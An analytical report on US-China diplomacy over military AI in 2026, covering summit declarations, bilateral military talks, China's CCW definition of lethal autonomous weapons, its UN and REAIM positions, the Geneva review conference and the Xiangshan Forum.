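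Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three presidents issued a peace declaration. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration would have been a natural place to restate the Lima commitment and bring Russia into it. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) lists their agreements as UN reform, fuel supplies, limits on international courts and the old vow about nuclear war, and does not mention AI among them.

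### The military talks of November 2026

The US and Chinese militaries met twice in November. Their working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reprints the substance of the account that the US Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, published by 4 November. Cynthia Carras, the department's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation, which also hosts the ministry's press conferences. They agreed that practical communication measures were important for reducing risk and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis.

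The ministry gave its account on 13 November, after a reporter cited the American one. In the bilingual text Xinhua carried, Chen Xi said the two sides had exchanged views on carrying out the presidents' consensus, strengthening communication, and avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. He did not name any participants or measures. Neither account mentions AI or whether the two sides had signed the memorandum promised in September.

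The Americans call the group "annual", but Chen called this its fourth meeting. If he was counting from the first session, in October 2020, the group has met four times in six years.

The second meeting, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, was part of the long-running talks on military safety at sea. According to the ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), the two sides discussed the situation at sea and in the air, reviewed a year's compliance with their rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and aircraft, considered ways to improve safety, and set the agenda for 2027. When a reporter asked on 26 November what those improvements were, Chen repeated the summary without naming any.

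The ministry's account of the Shanghai talks does not mention AI, although the subject is relevant to them. The two countries agreed the rules of behaviour in 2014 and 2015, largely with ships' captains and pilots in mind, who can talk to each other by radio. China has since flown a stealth drone from an amphibious assault ship. The officers at the talks could discuss how such an aircraft should behave near an American destroyer, and who would answer the radio, without any new agreement on AI. That would probably be the easiest place to start.

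A visit to China by Hegseth was also unsettled that month. On 13 November a reporter mentioned reports that he and the head of the US Pacific Command might come soon, and Chen replied that the two defence departments were coordinating on exchanges at various levels. On 26 November another reporter asked whether China would welcome the defence secretary. According to the record on Guangming Online, Chen did not say yes or no, but said that the two militaries were in regular dialogue, that relations were stable overall, and that China was willing to help carry out the presidents' consensus. Beijing may have been holding back the invitation as a bargaining chip, or the two sides may not have agreed on a date.

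### Why progress has been slow

American officials complain that China treats military contacts as a favour it can withdraw. They argue that crisis lines matter most when relations are bad, which is when Beijing tends to cut them. The record supports their complaint. Besides the cancellations of 2022, China suspended arms control talks in July 2024, and Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos that November, days after the Lima summit.

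China's foreign ministry blamed the July suspension on American arms sales to Taiwan, and the defence ministry also cited Taiwan when Dong refused to meet Austin. Dong's predecessor, Li Shangfu, had refused to meet Austin in 2023 while Li was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons. China argues that the United States cannot arm what Beijing considers a Chinese province and expect normal relations with the PLA. Xi made the point more mildly in Shenzhen, saying the United States should keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in the relationship.

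Technology controls are the third Chinese grievance and the one closest to AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that large disputes remain over AI chips and export controls. Days before the summit, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, and she objected to ideological lines and "closed and exclusive" circles in AI (China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). It is difficult for Chinese officials to discuss the safety of their most advanced models with a government that is trying to deny them the chips to build those models. The Americans worry that a frank exchange on testing would help a rival.

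These complaints explain the interruptions of 2022 to 2024 fairly well. They explain less well why AI was still missing from the published accounts in November 2026, when the military talks were running on schedule and the presidents were on good terms. Part of the reason is probably that the officers at these meetings have a mandate for ships, aircraft and telephones, while the officials with a mandate for AI come from trade and finance.

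Neither government seems eager to change that. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Less than two months earlier, Xi had told his forces to make more use of AI.

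## China's positions at the UN, the REAIM summits and the Xiangshan Forum

China has said much more about rules for military AI at the UN than in its talks with the United States. Its ambassador for disarmament affairs in Geneva, a foreign ministry official, does most of this work. The main venue is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. The defence ministry's spokesmen repeat many of the diplomats' phrases but leave out the definitions, under which China's proposed ban would cover little.

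### Five features of a banned weapon

On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban should cover only their use, which would leave countries free to develop them. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) notes that on the same day China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

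The two announcements were easier to reconcile than they looked, because China defined the weapons in question very narrowly. Lawfare quotes five features from the paper that China gave the CCW that year. China used them again, with small changes, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022):

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
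- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- No means of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2018 China used these features to define lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked even one of them did not count as one. In 2022 it used them to define only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and proposed regulating the "acceptable" ones. This brought China's position modestly closer to that of the countries that want wider rules.

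China suggested banning weapons with all five features, using the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a model. That protocol bans the use and transfer of the lasers but not their development, which is consistent with what the delegation said in 2018 about limiting the ban to use.

In the 2022 paper, an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous but always remains under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Each country would choose how to keep such weapons within these limits.

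### How a loitering munition fares

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose an operator sends one to look for air-defence radars. Its software picks a radar and steers the drone into a dive at it without anyone's approval, but the operator can call the drone back by radio until the last few seconds.

The munition is lethal. It may count as autonomous in China's sense, but this is unclear because no human helps choose the target, though one could intervene. It lacks the other three features: the operator can stop it, it attacks only what it identifies as a radar, and its software does not change after the manufacturer loads it. It therefore has at most two of the five features and falls outside the ban.

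Without the radio link, the munition would be lethal, autonomous and impossible to stop, but it would still look for radars and would not teach itself anything, so China's ban would not apply. The weapon would not be acceptable either, because no one could suspend it. China did not explain in 2022 how countries should treat weapons that fall between the two classes. This is a problem because an acceptable weapon could end up in neither class during a battle if an enemy jammed its radio.

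Even with a working link, being able to recall a weapon is of little use unless the operator can see what it is about to hit and has time to react. One person watching fifty munitions could meet the literal terms of the 2022 paper, but perhaps not Fu Cong's later demand that humans hold final decision-making power.

### The dispute over the definition

Critics say almost no real weapon would meet the test. A commander has no use for a drone that attacks regardless of target, since it might attack its own side, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calls the resulting line "remarkably narrow" and argues that it leaves out many systems China itself is developing. Using some of these could still break the law, for example if they failed to tell civilians from combatants in a crowded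 street.

Mako also worries that if software chooses a target and an officer only has the chance to stop it, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for a wrongful strike. China generally replies that humans are always ultimately responsible, but it has not specified who.

China argued for the narrow definition in 2022, and parts of its case are reasonable. Its diplomats said that the CCW does not exist to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that a broader discussion would make agreement harder. They pointed out that a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without endangering civilians, because its autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain", the sequence from observing a target to attacking it. Automating one link in that chain does not necessarily make an attack indiscriminate either. A general ban could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defences and restrict peaceful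 uses of the technology.

These are good reasons for leaving out reconnaissance drones and for looking at what the software does, but not for requiring a weapon to have all five features before countries ban it. A ban could exclude every unarmed drone and still cover, for example, weapons that hunt people without human approval, whether or not they learn. The evolution requirement is the hardest to defend on humanitarian grounds, since a weapon with fixed software can also kill the wrong people.

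Like many other governments, China wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but its prohibition would be narrower. A joint statement by 39 countries in September 2025, as Mako describes it, would prohibit systems without "context-appropriate human control." China would prohibit only systems that have no human control at all and also meet the four other conditions.

Mako describes the Chinese position as support for "meaningful human control", a phrase common in the Geneva talks. The phrase doesn't appear in China's 2022 paper, and *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from CISS at Tsinghua University, describes it as a scholars' concept rather than an official military term. The glossary defines it strictly, requiring human confirmation at critical points, such as when verifying the target and before executing a strike. This definition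 is precise enough to exclude real weapons, including the loitering munition, but the Chinese government has not adopted it.

### Position papers and speeches, 2021 to 2026

China's broadest statement on military AI is a position paper that its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented in December 2021 at the sixth review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li said that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons.

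The paper, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) published as a *Position Paper* on regulating military uses of AI, covers topics from strategy to research. Its most concrete passage, on technical safety, states that relevant weapon systems must be under human control and that countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. China also asked countries to train operators, hold humans ultimately responsible, restrict the military use of AI data, and avoid using technologies prematurely where the consequences could be serious. It eventually wanted a "universal international regime", but it proposed no inspections and no deadline.

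Much of what the defence ministry's spokesmen have said since then comes from this paper. It contains the appeal to major countries to be prudent and responsible, which Wu Qian made in 2023, as well as the objection to seeking absolute military advantage and the complaint about overstretching national security, which Jiang Bin raised in 2026. The sentence about weapon systems that appeared only in the English version of Jiang's March answer is a close copy of one that diplomats had published more than four years earlier. His answer referred to current American events but contained no new policy.

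Three later texts added rather little on weapons:

- The ethics paper that Li presented in November 2022, reported by Xinhua (2022), was about AI in general. Among the dangers that China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022) picks out from it are discrimination and harm to human dignity.
- In July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI, and China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to press a pause button at critical moments.
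- The arms control white paper of November 2025 put the State Council's authority behind positions that had mostly come from diplomats, and treated military AI as a new field for international rules alongside outer space and cyberspace.

In resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly asked countries for their views on military AI. China replied in 2025 with a submission from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*. *Opportunities and Challenges* promoted "a people-centered approach in military applications of AI" as a concept for others to adopt. It also proposed testing systems according to their risk and managing them by category, with each country writing its own laws to suit its conditions.

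The submission contains less on human control than the 2021 paper. China repeated that relevant weapon systems must be under human control but dropped the request that people be able to suspend them at any time. It also dropped the appeals for self-restraint in research and against premature use, and asked instead that safeguards should not hinder innovation. The Chinese original, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, has the same omissions, so translation did not cause them. The submission is shorter than the 2021 paper and refers to it approvingly, so China may have left these points out only for brevity. But it would probably have kept the request about suspending weapons if it were becoming more worried about losing control of them.

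Shen Jian, China's current disarmament ambassador, spoke at UN informal exchanges on military AI on 15 June 2026. According to the summary posted by Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called military use of AI an "irreversible trend" and asked for a consensus-based framework with universal participation. He also said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times". Jiang Bin used nearly the same wording at the ministry's press conference three months later.

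### Votes and endorsements

China has been much more willing to publish its own principles than to endorse those written by others. Since 2023, it has had to decide whether to support three kinds of non-binding text: the documents of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the US-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, and UN General Assembly resolutions. The First Committee in the table is the Assembly's disarmament committee, where countries vote on such resolutions before the full Assembly does.

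| Text | Support | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 states | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states by late 2024 | Did not join |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | Abstained |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 states | Did not endorse |
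| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Adopted by a large majority | Sent its 2025 submission in response |
| First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 for | Abstained |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 states on Spain's list | Did not endorse |
| First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Not among the five against |

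The counts for the first two REAIM documents come from the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), which reports that neither China nor the United States endorsed the third. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report, says that 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the summit. More joined afterwards, and the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 signatories, not including China.

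China says it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but that countries must first agree on what they are regulating. According to Mako, its delegation told the First Committee in October 2025 that it would back negotiations "when the conditions are mature". A month later, in its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW, China called the convention the most appropriate forum, insisted on consensus, and asked for a balance between military security and humanitarian concerns. China also abstained on a resolution that urged faster progress, which is consistent with these positions.

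Mako offers a less generous explanation, that the narrow definition helps keep countries divided and so preserves room for the PLA's plans. China's argument is somewhat circular, because its own definition is one of the things countries can't agree on. Even so, China has been less of an obstacle than the United States and Russia, which voted against the resolutions of 2025 and 2026.

China endorsed the first REAIM document in The Hague but refused the next one in Seoul, which is harder to explain. An objection to holding such talks outside the UN would not account for the change, because the Hague summit was also outside the UN. One possible reason is that the Seoul document called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That would cover early warning and the advice a leader receives. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed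 on a much narrower statement about human control over the decision itself.

The A Coruña document contained 20 principles, and the ones that Dawn lists should not have troubled Beijing much. China's own papers had asked for human responsibility, risk assessment and training. China was most likely to dislike the principle on sharing information about national oversight, since it discloses little about how it reviews new weapons, but countries had to share only what was consistent with their national security. Beijing had even less reason to sign once Washington had also declined.

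The Political Declaration also overlaps with China's 2021 paper. Both call for trained operators and a way to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The most likely obstacle to China's endorsement is that the United States wrote the declaration and then invited other countries to join, whereas China wants rules to come from a process in which all countries take part. That principle is defensible, and it also spares China from endorsing a rival's text.

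### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States faced the question of a treaty at the CCW's seventh review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven countries wanted the draft a year sooner.

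They got neither. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and early on 21 November the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries have two years to suggest rules, which may be binding or optional.

China was among the more accommodating states. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, groups it with Iran and with European and NATO states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. That phrase covers quite different positions, since a country that is willing to accept a protocol may only mean that it won't block one.

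China gave up little by taking this stance. Russia was already blocking a treaty, and the consensus rule would have let China block any later draft it disliked. China could appear more cooperative than the United States without accepting any limits on its own weapons. The outcome also suits its stated preferences fairly well, since the talks stay in the CCW, proceed by consensus and need not end in a treaty.

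China's willingness could still be sincere, because it has good reason to want a protocol built on the five features, which would restrain almost nobody. If China accepts a ban on weapons that have only some of those features when the talks turn to the definition, it will have changed its policy.

According to Bot Mutiny, the United States said that same week that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. This fits Bessent's account of their meeting in Shenzhen, but both accounts come from the American side.

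### The Beijing Xiangshan Forum

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum is the Chinese defence establishment's own annual security conference. The China Association for Military Science, which is attached to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, founded it in 2006 and runs it with the China Institute for International Strategic Studies. The defence ministry publicizes the forum, and the minister addresses foreign officers and officials there.

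Dong Jun spoke there on 16 September 2026. CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) reports that he called for more dialogue as competition in AI and outer space increases, and for major powers to do more for security. Delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions attended, including Singapore's defence minister and a North Korean vice-minister. Dong emphasised rivalry between states, as the spokesmen usually do in their answers, and his call for dialogue did not commit the PLA to anything.

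The Xiangshan Forum's discussions of AI cover mostly the same topics as the CCW talks in Geneva, including the risk of losing control of military systems. Delegates at Xiangshan only exchange views, while CCW members have to agree on a text and REAIM asks governments to endorse one.

This arrangement lets the hosts summarise the delegates' views themselves. The day before Dong's speech, Xie Siqiang presented human control in PLA Daily as the consensus of past delegates. Many of them probably do favour it, but no government voted on his wording, and the foreign officers in the audience may have had quite different ideas of what "control" would require.
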